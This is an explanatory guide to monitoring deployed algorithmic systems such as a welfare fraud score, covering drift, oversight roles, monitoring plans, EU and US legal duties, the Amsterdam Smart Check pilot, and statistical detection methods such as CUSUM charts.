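# Human oversight of algorithmic systems in use: monitoring them, revising them and informing the people affected

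## What it means to oversee a system while it is in use

Human oversight means that an organisation assigns particular people to monitor an algorithmic system while it runs and intervene to reduce the risks it creates. An algorithmic system is software that produces scores, decisions, text or actions, together with the people and procedures that use its output. Examples include a tool that scores benefit applications to select some for checking, a tool that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan, a chatbot that answers customers, and an agent that carries out tasks online for its user. The definition includes staff and procedures because whether a score harms an applicant depends on what a caseworker does after seeing it.

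A provider is the organisation that builds and supplies a system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, separates the two roles in much the same way. One organisation can have both roles, as when a city develops a fraud score for its own welfare department. Affected people are those the system's output is about or directed at, whether or not they use the system themselves, such as a benefits applicant who may never learn that a score exists.

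Providers and deployers see different things once a system is in use. In health care, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers monitor technical performance after release, such as the stability of the software, while the organisations that adopt the system monitor its effects on clinical work and users. Neither has all the information, and combining it is hard because separate organisations hold the data.

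The meaning of "oversight" is unsettled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, as everything from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and allows for it to be spread over several people and organisations. It counts oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe. This is a demanding condition, because an official who signs off every decision and never changes one has reduced no risk. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "oversight" for review after the fact and for policy and governance, and uses "control" for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. The broad sense suits everyday practice better, since the person who spots a bad output is often the one who stops it. But the narrow sense is a useful warning that an organisation can truthfully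 say it oversees a system even if it only reviews harm after it has happened.

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 2,000 applications a month, and a score flags 200 of them for investigation. At launch, investigators find errors in 80 of the 200. The score's precision, the share of flagged applications that contain an error, is therefore 80 ÷ 200, or 40 per cent. This is the baseline against which the office compares later results. The other 120 people flagged, 6 per cent of everyone who applies, are investigated even though their applications contain no error. The office does not know how many errors the remaining 1,800 applications contain, because it investigates only those the score flags.

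### Why approval before launch is not enough

Even if the office tested the score thoroughly and approved it based on the results, the approval holds only for the applicants, records and working habits of the test period, and these change over time.

The population applying to the office can change. If a factory closes, the office starts hearing from people who have never claimed before, with redundancy payments and mortgages that few earlier applicants had. The meaning of the data can also change. If the city's registry changes how it records shared addresses, an entry that used to suggest an undeclared partner may now mostly describe students in a shared flat. Staff may come to use the system differently. In the first months investigators read the whole file and treat the flag as a hint, but a year later, with a backlog, they may treat it as a finding. Another department may borrow the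 score to pick existing claimants for review, a use that nobody tested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot from 2016, as an example of a system that was used in unintended ways only after release.

A system can also change what it measures. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which named this problem in machine learning, gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, and the higher payments push some of them into default, so the prediction helps cause the outcome it forecast. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome. If police go to a street because a system forecasts crime there, their presence may deter the crime. Operators can retrain the model on fresh data, but as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the retrained model shifts the data again and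 soon needs retraining itself.

The benefits office has a related difficulty. It gets labels, meaning the true outcomes of cases, only for applications that the score has flagged. If it retrains the score on those labels alone, the new version learns only about the sort of applicant the old version flagged. Both cases are feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or the data people use to judge it.

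Amsterdam tried something very close to the invented office, and took unusual care over it. Its Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, the gap nearly disappeared. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did, and it promised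 close monitoring during the pilot.

In mid-2023, the model went live on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged women at a rate 22 per cent higher than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the city had wanted fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. The city shelved the project in late November.

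The reasons for this are only partly clear. The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily picked out only about 7 per cent of people. That mismatch existed before launch, and a higher cut-off would have compensated for it. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. Amsterdam is therefore better evidence of a gap between testing and live use than of gradual change over the years. The city learned of the problems only because it kept counting after launch. However, the model entirely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no current human decisions to compare it with.

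The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), a non-binding text agreed by European governments, asks those who assess a system's effect on human rights "to evaluate continuously" its context, purpose, accuracy, side effects and scale. It calls for tests before, during and after deployment. If a test shows a significant restriction of rights, the operator should fix the system at once or suspend it until a fix is ready. The AI Act has since made some of this monitoring a legal duty.

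### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and outcomes, that can make a system worse. Write X for what the system knows about a case and Y for the true outcome. The probability of meeting a given combination of the two splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, sorts drift by which probability changes, P(Y | X) or P(X | Y). P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome given the information about the case, and P(X | Y) is the probability of that information given the outcome.

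In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a supermarket camera trained to recognise fruit in July may be used on crates of clementines in December. Apples look the same as before, but the mix of items on the scale has changed, and the training data included few examples of many of them. The redundant factory workers cause a covariate shift for the benefits office, as long as errors remain as common as before among applicants with the same recorded facts.

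Label shift means that the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), changes while the distribution of evidence given each outcome, P(X | Y), does not. Influenza causes the same cough and fever in January as in July, but far more people have it in January, so a cough then is more likely to mean flu. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the evidence, as diseases cause symptoms.

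Label shift can make a score less precise even when the score itself has not changed. Suppose a clearer application form halves the number of applications with errors, and the office keeps the same cut-off. The score still flags the same fraction of the applications with errors, so it now finds 40 a month instead of 80. It also wrongly flags the same fraction of correct applications, and because there are slightly more of those, that number rises slightly from 120 a month. Precision drops from 40 per cent to just under 25 per cent (40 ÷ 160), so more than three-quarters of the people the office investigates have done nothing wrong, up from 60 per cent.

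Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself, so the same facts come to correspond to a different outcome. When a medical guideline lowers the limit for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 is now classed as having high blood pressure, although nothing about the patient has changed. A new rule on how to count a lodger's rent would have the same effect on benefit applications. This is perhaps the hardest kind of drift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a predictive model tries to estimate.

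These distinctions affect what an overseer can see and when. New kinds of applicant show up in the incoming files the same day, but concept drift shows up only once outcomes arrive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for telling the kinds apart, and notes that labels after deployment are slow and costly to get. In practice the kinds mix. The factory closure may bring in new applicants and more mistakes, from people filling in the form for the first time. Some problems are not drift. If investigators stop reading the files and just trust the flag, every distribution in the database can look the same as before.

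### The oversight cycle

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide what to do, and intervene. They then monitor again, since an intervention may fail or cause new damage.

In the benefits office, an analyst finds one month that only 60 of the 200 flagged applications contained an error, down from 80. Assessing the risk means working out what harm this does and to whom. This month 140 people were investigated needlessly instead of 120, and if most of the extra 20 are lone parents, the problem is more serious than the total suggests. The manager then decides whether to raise the cut-off, ask the provider to retrain the score, suspend it, or leave it alone for another month. Leaving it alone counts as a decision only if somebody chooses it and records why. The manager can use next month's count to check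 whether the choice was a good one.

The loop breaks easily. Monitoring fails if the figures arrive late, nobody notices a change in them, or the person who notices misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority or the means. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar behind the framework, that an overseer needs power over the system and its effects, a sufficient view of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. A manager who receives excellent statistics but cannot switch the score off, because the contract leaves that to the provider, meets the second requirement but not necessarily the other two.

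The cycle also needs a reporting step. Gaube and colleagues have overseers document their decisions and pass warnings to one another, but they include no separate step for telling applicants, authorities and the public. Besides being fair, this step has a practical use, because an applicant who knows that a score singled her out can object, and her objection gives overseers evidence that no dashboard contains. The Council of Europe explicitly asks authorities to explain the system to the people it may affect, let them contest its results, and feed what the authorities learn back into the system so that it does not repeat its mistakes.

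### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Different people repeat this cycle at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. They illustrate them with a hospital where software examines CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding.

Real-time oversight means checking and correcting individual outputs as the system produces them. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan, sees that the software has mislabelled a harmless calcification as blood, and changes the report before anyone treats the patient. People in this position can miss such errors, and both time pressure and excessive trust in the software make that more likely.

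Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Compliance officers and regulators read audit findings, reports of adverse events and patients' claims, and compare them with the software's approved use. They can order retraining, restrict the software or withdraw its certificate.

Systemic oversight means watching results in aggregate over weeks or years and changing the system or its use. In the hospital, this falls to senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers. Every week or month they review alert rates, clusters of cases where radiologists overruled the software, and what happened after an update. They may have the model retrained, limit its use to certain patients, or suspend it. They may also leave the software alone and change staff training or the order in which radiologists read scans. The layers depend on one another, and one person can work in more than one. For example,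 the radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the safety team that this is the fifth such calcification since the new scanner arrived.

Systemic oversight is the main subject here because it can catch failures that are invisible in individual cases. Suppose 20 investigators share the benefits office's 200 flagged applications, ten each. At launch, each finds four errors in an average month. If precision falls from 40 to 30 per cent, each finds three on average. None of them has reason to notice, because even if nothing were wrong, an investigator would find three or fewer in about 38 per cent of months. Across the office, the average falls from 80 to 60, and chance alone would produce a total that low in only about one month in 400.

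## Writing the monitoring plan before launch

A monitoring plan sets out what an organisation will measure while a system runs, how often, who will do it, and which results require someone to act. The benefits office should write its plan before the score goes live, while it can still measure how well staff select files without the score, a comparison that Amsterdam's pilot lacked. The office can also still get data access and an off switch into the contract, which will be much harder after signing. Writing the plan early also lets the office agree on what counts as a poor result before anyone has one to explain. A manager who agrees in January that 60 errors in 200 flagged applications is too few will find it harder in June to dismiss the same figure as a one-off.

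### Listing the risks

The plan starts with a list of what could go wrong. People tend to list the things they already know how to measure, so a checklist from outside helps. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4. Applied to the benefits office, the categories bring up quite different risks:

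- Functionality, or whether the system still works as intended. The share of flagged applications that contain an error may fall.
- Operations, or whether the service keeps running. The nightly import from the city registry may fail, leaving the score to work with old addresses.
- Human factors, or how people and the system interact. Investigators may start treating a flag as a finding.
- Security. Applicants, or an adviser who sells the trick, may work out which answers keep a file from being flagged.
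- Compliance with laws and rules. Another department may borrow the score for a use that nobody approved.
- Large-scale impacts. Eligible people may stop applying because they have heard about the investigations.

None of the six headings is specifically about discrimination. The closest item is a workshop participant's question, listed under large-scale impacts, about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. An office that only filled in the six headings could miss the problem Amsterdam had, so it should also ask whom each risk on the list would harm most.

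NIST drew the categories from a review of 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 people. In the third, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though they could choose more than one role. Nobody recorded the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the organisers' notes by theme. The report is therefore a good record of what practitioners worry about, mostly in connection with generative AI, but it can't show how common the problems are or which remedies work.

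The gaps participants described were mostly in how to judge monitoring results and act on them. They had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and too few reliable labels to check outputs against. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreement on which deviations from them should trigger a review. One participant said the plan was unclear once monitoring had detected an anomaly. Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

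### From a risk to an action

Each risk on the list gets a row in the plan. The row starts with an indicator, a number that would change if the risk came true, and must end with an action. For the risk of needless investigations, the office can use precision as the indicator. The data source needs more care than it usually gets, because precision depends on the codes that investigators enter when they close a file. If the code for "error" also covers a mistyped postcode, precision will look better than it is. The baseline must use the same codes.

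How often to monitor depends on how fast harm builds up and how soon there are enough cases to count. Some workshop participants wondered whether "continuous" monitoring means continuous. Precision can't be monitored continuously, because the office has to wait until investigators have closed the month's files.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* distinguishes triggers that limit how far performance may drop below the baseline from triggers that set a fixed minimum. With a baseline of 40 per cent, a limit of a 10-point drop and a minimum of 30 per cent are equivalent until someone updates the baseline. Suppose precision slips to 34 per cent, no trigger fires, and the office adopts 34 as its new baseline after a routine update. The first kind of trigger now lets precision fall to 24 per cent before anyone has to act, while the fixed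 minimum still requires action at 30. A plan with only the first kind can therefore let a system get worse in small, individually acceptable steps. The office can use statistics to work out how small a drop it can distinguish from chance, but deciding how many needless investigations are too many is a judgement about people that the office has to make itself.

The row ends with a person and an action. It should name an individual and a deputy rather than a team, so that someone can be reached during holidays. The person must be able to take the action without first asking for permission.

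Four rows of the benefits office's plan might look like this, with invented names:

| Risk | Indicator and data source | Baseline | How often | Trigger | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations increase | Errors found among flagged applications, from investigators' closing codes | 80 of 200 (40%) | Monthly | 60 errors or fewer, or precision of 30% or less | Berg, head of investigations | Reads 30 of the files within a week; may raise the cut-off or stop using the score |
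| Lone parents get more wrong flags than other applicants | Share of applicants flagged without an error, by household type on the form | 6% in both groups | Quarterly | Gap of 2 percentage points or more | Osei, equality officer | May return the office to selection by hand until the cause is known |
| The provider changes the score without notice | Scores of 100 old applications, run through the system again | Same scores as at launch | Weekly | Any difference the provider has not announced | Lind, contract manager | Demands the previous version back within two days, as the contract allows |
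| Investigators trust the flag and stop reading | Agreement with a second reader who sees neither the score nor the first result, on 20 closed files | 18 of 20 | Monthly | 15 or fewer | Moreau, training lead | Goes through the disputed files with the team; may lower caseloads |

The trigger in the first row will hardly ever fire by chance, but the one in the fourth row will give a false alarm about once every two years even if true agreement stays at 90 per cent. That is tolerable because a false alarm in the fourth row leads to an afternoon of discussion, whereas stopping the score disrupts the whole office.

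The second row is quarterly because the groups are small. If lone parents file 300 of the 2,000 monthly applications, about 18 of them get a wrong flag in an ordinary month, and a count of 14 or 22 could easily be chance. The form already records household type, but not ethnicity or health, which the law protects more strictly. The regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The clause does not oblige deployers to look for bias, but if they use such data to do so, they have to show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

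The "any difference" trigger in the third row works because this scoring system always gives the same file the same score. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so the trigger would go off every week and people would soon ignore it.

### What the law requires

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. According to the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's official page, *Article 72*, the provider must follow this plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risk. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The European Commission originally had to lay down a binding template for the plan. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission now only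 has to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027, but the plan is still compulsory.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, pass relevant information back to the provider, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Stricter reporting duties apply to serious incidents. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. The office's plan should set a longer period if data protection law permits one, because comparing a month with the same month last year requires logs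 that are at least twelve months old.

Article 26 does not mention a written plan for deployers, but an office would probably struggle to tell when it had "reason to consider" suspending a score if it had not first decided what would count as a reason.

None of this applies yet to a system like the office's. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments delayed the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes judging eligibility for public benefits, so it probably covers the score. The Commission's template may arrive only three months before the duties begin, and anyone who launches before it arrives has to do without it. For AI in regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act update*, a notice from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

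Systems already in use have more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new obligations unless its design changes significantly, in which case they all apply. For certain systems used by public authorities, FEDIL lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption may discourage an office from retraining an ageing scoring system, because retraining might count as a significant change and bring the full set of duties forward, while letting the system deteriorate would not.

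In the United States, the main federal duty falls on the agency that uses the system. The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, people's rights, health or access to government services. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it as M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Agencies must test such systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible", to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or context. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

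An agency can avoid this requirement in two ways. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and certify the waiver again every year. Under the memorandum, each agency chooses its own indicators and triggers. An American benefits agency would therefore already have to monitor, with little instruction on how. A European one can expect a template but has no duty under the Act until late 2027 at the earliest.

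The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in the purchasing process to assess risks and impacts. Agencies should plan monitoring before the contract is final, because a plan usually needs things that only the provider can supply.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The provider of the benefits score knows when it changed the software, what data it trained the score on, and how well the score works for other customers. The office knows who applied, what investigators found and who complained. Rao and colleagues quote a 2024 study of transparency among AI developers, which observed that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns. Sharing has legal limits, since activity logs may contain personal data that the deployer can't pass on without consent.

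Sharing counts avoids much of this problem. Each month the office can send the provider a table showing how many flagged applications in each score band did and did not contain an error. The table contains no names, and the provider can use it to check whether higher scores still go with more errors. If a band holds only two or three people, the office should merge it with the next one so that nobody can recognise them.

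In return, the provider should announce each new version before releasing it and keep the old one ready. It should also tell the office whether precision is falling for other customers, because only the provider can make that comparison and it quickly narrows down the cause. If precision drops at every office in the same month, the problem is probably in the software, but if it drops at only one, that office should look first at its own applicants, data and staff.

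A deployer with no access to the model can still test it. For testing before launch, Vought tells such agencies to query the service and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. Both methods work just as well after launch, but querying the service is safer, because a provider that knows which files are in the test may tune the score to them, perhaps without meaning to. The benefits office therefore sends its 100 old applications through the ordinary channel, mixed in with the week's new ones and marked in its own records so that nobody acts on them.

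The amended AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. The office is a customer, so it has to negotiate its own terms with the provider: the monthly exchange of figures, notice of changes, the right to the previous version, and a phone number to call when a trigger fires.

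### How plans fail

Many systems may have no plan at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* reports that only 9 per cent of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a review that Muralidharan and colleagues published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in October 2024. They read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them. The true share of devices with a plan could well be higher, because such a study is narrower than a plan and a manufacturer may monitor a device without the summary mentioning it.

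A newer count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers FDA-cleared devices up to December 2025 and could link only 34 of them, or 2.5 per cent, to a registered prospective trial. If there is this little evidence from before launch, more problems are left for monitoring to find afterwards.

A monitoring plan can still fail if no one is responsible for acting on the results. Suppose the first row of the office's table had everything except Berg's name. In March, investigators find 58 errors in the 200 flagged applications, below the level that should trigger action. The analyst puts the figure in the monthly report, as the plan requires. The head of investigations assumes that the provider is dealing with it, but the provider does not receive the report. The director notices in June. If the figure has stayed at 58 each month, then by the end of May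 66 more people have been investigated needlessly than would have been at the launch rate, even though the monitoring detected the drop in March.

Naming someone who lacks the power to act is hardly better, and Gaube and colleagues warn that it creates an illusion of human control. The office can easily check whether the person named has that power by rehearsing each action before launch. If Berg tries to raise the cut-off on a test copy and finds that only the provider's engineers can do it, and that they need three weeks' notice, the office still has time to change the contract or the row.

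Other plans measure the wrong thing because it is easy to collect. Participants in the NIST workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The office's software records its own response times and outages, so a first dashboard will probably show those. They would stay green even if investigators stopped reading files altogether. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which compares the monitoring of medical algorithms with that of drugs, argues that even error rates can mislead in this way, because monitoring only the algorithm's performance gives too little weight to the people around it. It cites a study of eye-disease screening in Thai clinics that also looked at how the system affected patients and how nurses made decisions with it. A simple test for any indicator is to imagine that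 the risk has come true and ask whether the number would change.

Even a well-chosen indicator can become misleading once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law, which the workshop participants also raised. Suppose the director judges the head of investigations on precision alone. The head can easily improve it by raising the cut-off until the score flags only the most obvious cases, say 50 a month, of which 35 contain an error. Precision rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Fewer people go through a needless investigation, which is a gain, but the office now misses 45 of the 80 errors it used to find each month, and the precision figure does not show this loss. This is why the first row of the table includes a count as well as a percentage. Because 35 errors is well below 60, the trigger fires and someone has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

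## Detecting a fall in performance

The first row of the benefits office's plan requires Berg, the head of investigations, to act when investigators find 60 errors or fewer among the month's 200 flagged applications. A higher threshold would catch a fall sooner but raise more false alarms, which send staff looking for a fault that does not exist. Before launch, the office can calculate how soon a threshold would catch a fall and how often it would raise a false alarm. The calculations below apply to systems that score or classify cases, where someone eventually learns whether an output was right.

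### Changed data and worse performance

According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, overseers should run two separate kinds of statistical test. Each has a null hypothesis, H0, which the overseer keeps unless the evidence against it is strong, and an alternative, H1. One test is about the data:

H0: p₀ = p₁ against H1: p₀ ≠ p₁

Here p₀ is the distribution of cases before launch and p₁ is the distribution now. The other test is about performance:

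H0: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H1: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M is whatever measure the organisation has chosen, such as precision, and τ (tau) is the largest fall it will tolerate.

The two tests can easily give different results. Suppose the share of lone parents among the office's 2,000 monthly applicants rises from 15 to 20 per cent. Chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one comparison in 10,000, so the office rejects the first null hypothesis. But the score may work just as well for lone parents as for everyone else, in which case precision stays at 40 per cent and nothing needs fixing. With 2,000 applications a month, the test will also detect shifts too small to matter, and if the office monitors every field on the form, some field will nearly always have changed. If the office revised its score each time, it would constantly be revising a score that still works. With concept drift,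 precision can also fall while the applicants' data look the same as before.

A change in the data is therefore a reason to check performance soon, but a poor reason for anything more drastic. The paper proposes testing first whether the data have changed, then, if they have, whether performance has worsened, and then looking for the groups affected. This order reduces the number of labels needed, but the benefits office gets labels from its investigations anyway, so it should test precision every month whatever the result of the data test.

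The tolerance τ affects what the office can conclude from a monthly figure. If investigators find 66 errors in a month's 200 cases, precision is 33 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much a monthly figure varies by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. So 33 is two standard errors below 40, and precision has probably fallen. But if the office tolerates a fall of 5 points, it has to compare 33 with 35. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the office has almost no evidence that the fall is intolerable.

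The office also has to choose M carefully, because a system can get worse in one respect and not in another. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration deteriorated, meaning that the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the injury occurred. A hospital that treats everyone above a 20 per cent predicted risk would then treat too many or too few people, even though the ranking was still right. The review also describes a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which models predicting deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually.

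### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

A gradual decline is hard to detect one month at a time. The simplest monthly rule raises an alarm when the count is more than two standard errors below the baseline. For the office's count of errors, one standard error is √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 6.9, so the alarm comes at 66 errors or fewer. If investigators find 68, 67 and 69 errors in successive months, the rule raises no alarm. Yet the three-month total of 204 errors in 600 cases is three standard errors below the baseline, which is much stronger evidence of a fall than a single month at 66.

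A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the method in 1954. The office first decides which fall it wants to catch, here from 40 to 30 per cent. It then gives each closed file a weight according to how much likelier the result would be after the fall than before it. An investigation finds no error with probability 0.6 before the fall and 0.7 after it, and finds an error with probability 0.4 before and 0.3 after. Taking logarithms of the ratios lets the office add the weights instead of multiplying:

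No error found: ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) = +0.154

Error found: ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) = −0.288

The office adds each weight w to a running sum S, which never goes below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

The sum starts at zero, and two files without an error raise it to 0.308. A file with an error then lowers it to 0.021. Another error would make it negative, so it would go back to zero. Without this floor, the sum would fall well below zero in a good year, which could hide a later fall in precision. The office sets the alarm at 5. When the sum reaches 5, the results since it last left zero are at least e⁵, or about 148, times as likely at 30 per cent precision as at 40.

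At 40 per cent precision, the average file lowers the sum by 0.0226, and at 30 per cent it raises the sum by 0.0216. An approximation due to Abraham Wald, who developed this kind of sequential testing, then gives the average number of files before an alarm:

False alarm, with precision still at 40 per cent: (e⁵ − 5 − 1) ÷ 0.0226 ≈ 6,300 files, or 31 months

Correct alarm, after a fall to 30 per cent: (5 − 1 + e⁻⁵) ÷ 0.0216 ≈ 185 files, or just under a month

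Both figures are slightly too low, because the sum usually goes a little past 5 instead of landing on it. Correcting for this gives roughly 7,500 and 190 files. The 31 months is an average, so the office has about a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm in its first year.

The table compares the CUSUM with two monthly rules, assuming that the fall starts on the first day of a month.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 35% | Average time to detect a fall to 30% |
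|---|---|---|---|
| 60 errors or fewer in a month (the plan's trigger) | 400 months | 13 months | 1.9 months |
| 66 errors or fewer in a month (two standard errors) | 40 months | 3.3 months | 1.2 months |
| CUSUM with the alarm at 5 | 31 months | 2.8 months | 0.9 months |

The CUSUM is only a little faster than the two-standard-error rule at detecting a fall of this size, and it gives slightly more false alarms. With 200 cases a month, one month provides about enough evidence to detect such a fall, so little is lost by starting afresh each month. The CUSUM helps more when a fall is sudden and large. If precision suddenly fell to 20 per cent, it would raise the alarm after about 75 files, or 11 days, whereas a monthly rule has to wait for the month to end.

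The plan's own trigger is the slowest, taking more than a year on average to detect a fall to 35 per cent. Since Berg's first task after an alarm is only to read 30 files, the office can tolerate more false alarms at that stage. It could use the CUSUM to start the reading and keep the figure of 60 for deciding whether to stop using the score.

These figures assume that the true launch precision was 40 per cent. If the office estimated it from a single month of 200 cases, the estimate could easily be 3 percentage points out. With a true launch precision of 37 per cent, the CUSUM would give a false alarm about every 6 months instead of every 31. The office should therefore collect several months of results before it fixes the baseline. It could perhaps do this during a trial in which the score runs but staff still select files in the old way, and also investigate a sample of the files the score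 flags.

### Groups with few cases

An average can hide a fall in one group. Suppose 40 of the 200 monthly flags concern lone parents. If precision for them drops from 40 to 30 per cent, investigators find 12 errors in their files instead of 16. If precision for the other 160 people rises slightly, and investigators find 68 errors in their files instead of 64, the total is still 80 and none of the rules in the table above will be triggered.

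Checking the group on its own helps, but it takes time. With precision still at 40 per cent, 12 errors or fewer among 40 cases would turn up by chance in about one month in eight. The usual formula for the number of cases a test needs is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is 0.4 and p₁ is 0.3. If the office accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. The result is 142 cases. The whole office reaches that number in about three weeks, but the lone parents' group needs some three and a half months. For a fall of 5 points instead of 10, it would need more than 14 months.

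Watching the group is still much better than waiting for the problem to show up in overall precision. If precision falls only for lone parents, the office's overall precision drops from 40 to 38 per cent, and detecting that drop takes about 3,700 cases, or a year and a half.

The office can also accept weaker evidence for small groups. If it tolerates a 20 per cent risk of a false alarm, it needs 64 cases from the group, or about seven weeks' worth. That seems reasonable if an alarm only leads someone to read files, and it keeps small groups from waiting the longest for help.

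Sometimes nobody knows in advance which group to watch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* suggests searching for the group, above some minimum size, for which the system's performance has fallen furthest. This can uncover combinations that no one thought of, such as older applicants with a registered lodger. But the worst of a hundred groups will look bad by chance alone, so the office should treat the results as suspicions and test them on the following months' cases.

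### Late and missing labels

The calculations so far assume that investigators close every file promptly, but some files take longer, and these may differ from the rest. Suppose that by the middle of April investigators have closed 150 of March's 200 flagged files and found 48 errors, so that precision appears to be 32 per cent. The other 50 files are still open because applicants are disputing the findings, and 32 of them turn out to contain an error. March's final figure is therefore 80 out of 200, or 40 per cent, the same as the baseline. To avoid this false alarm, the office should group files by the month in which the score flagged them and wait until nearly all are closed. This wait adds to the detection times in the table. If most files take six weeks to close, the office will learn of a fall to 30 per cent about two and a half months after it starts.

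While it waits, the office can compare recent scores with earlier ones, a method Guan and colleagues describe for cases where no labels are available. If the score suddenly puts 300 applications above the cut-off instead of 200, something has changed, though the office can't yet tell whether the score has become worse. Another option is to use an early substitute for the label. A hospital, for example, may use readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome it will know only after 90 days. Such substitutes can become less reliable over time, so the hospital has to keep checking them against the real outcome.

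Errors in the 1,800 unflagged applications are harder to track because these applications are never labelled. The score can miss more and more of these errors while its precision holds steady. The only dependable way to detect this is to check a random sample of the unflagged applications.

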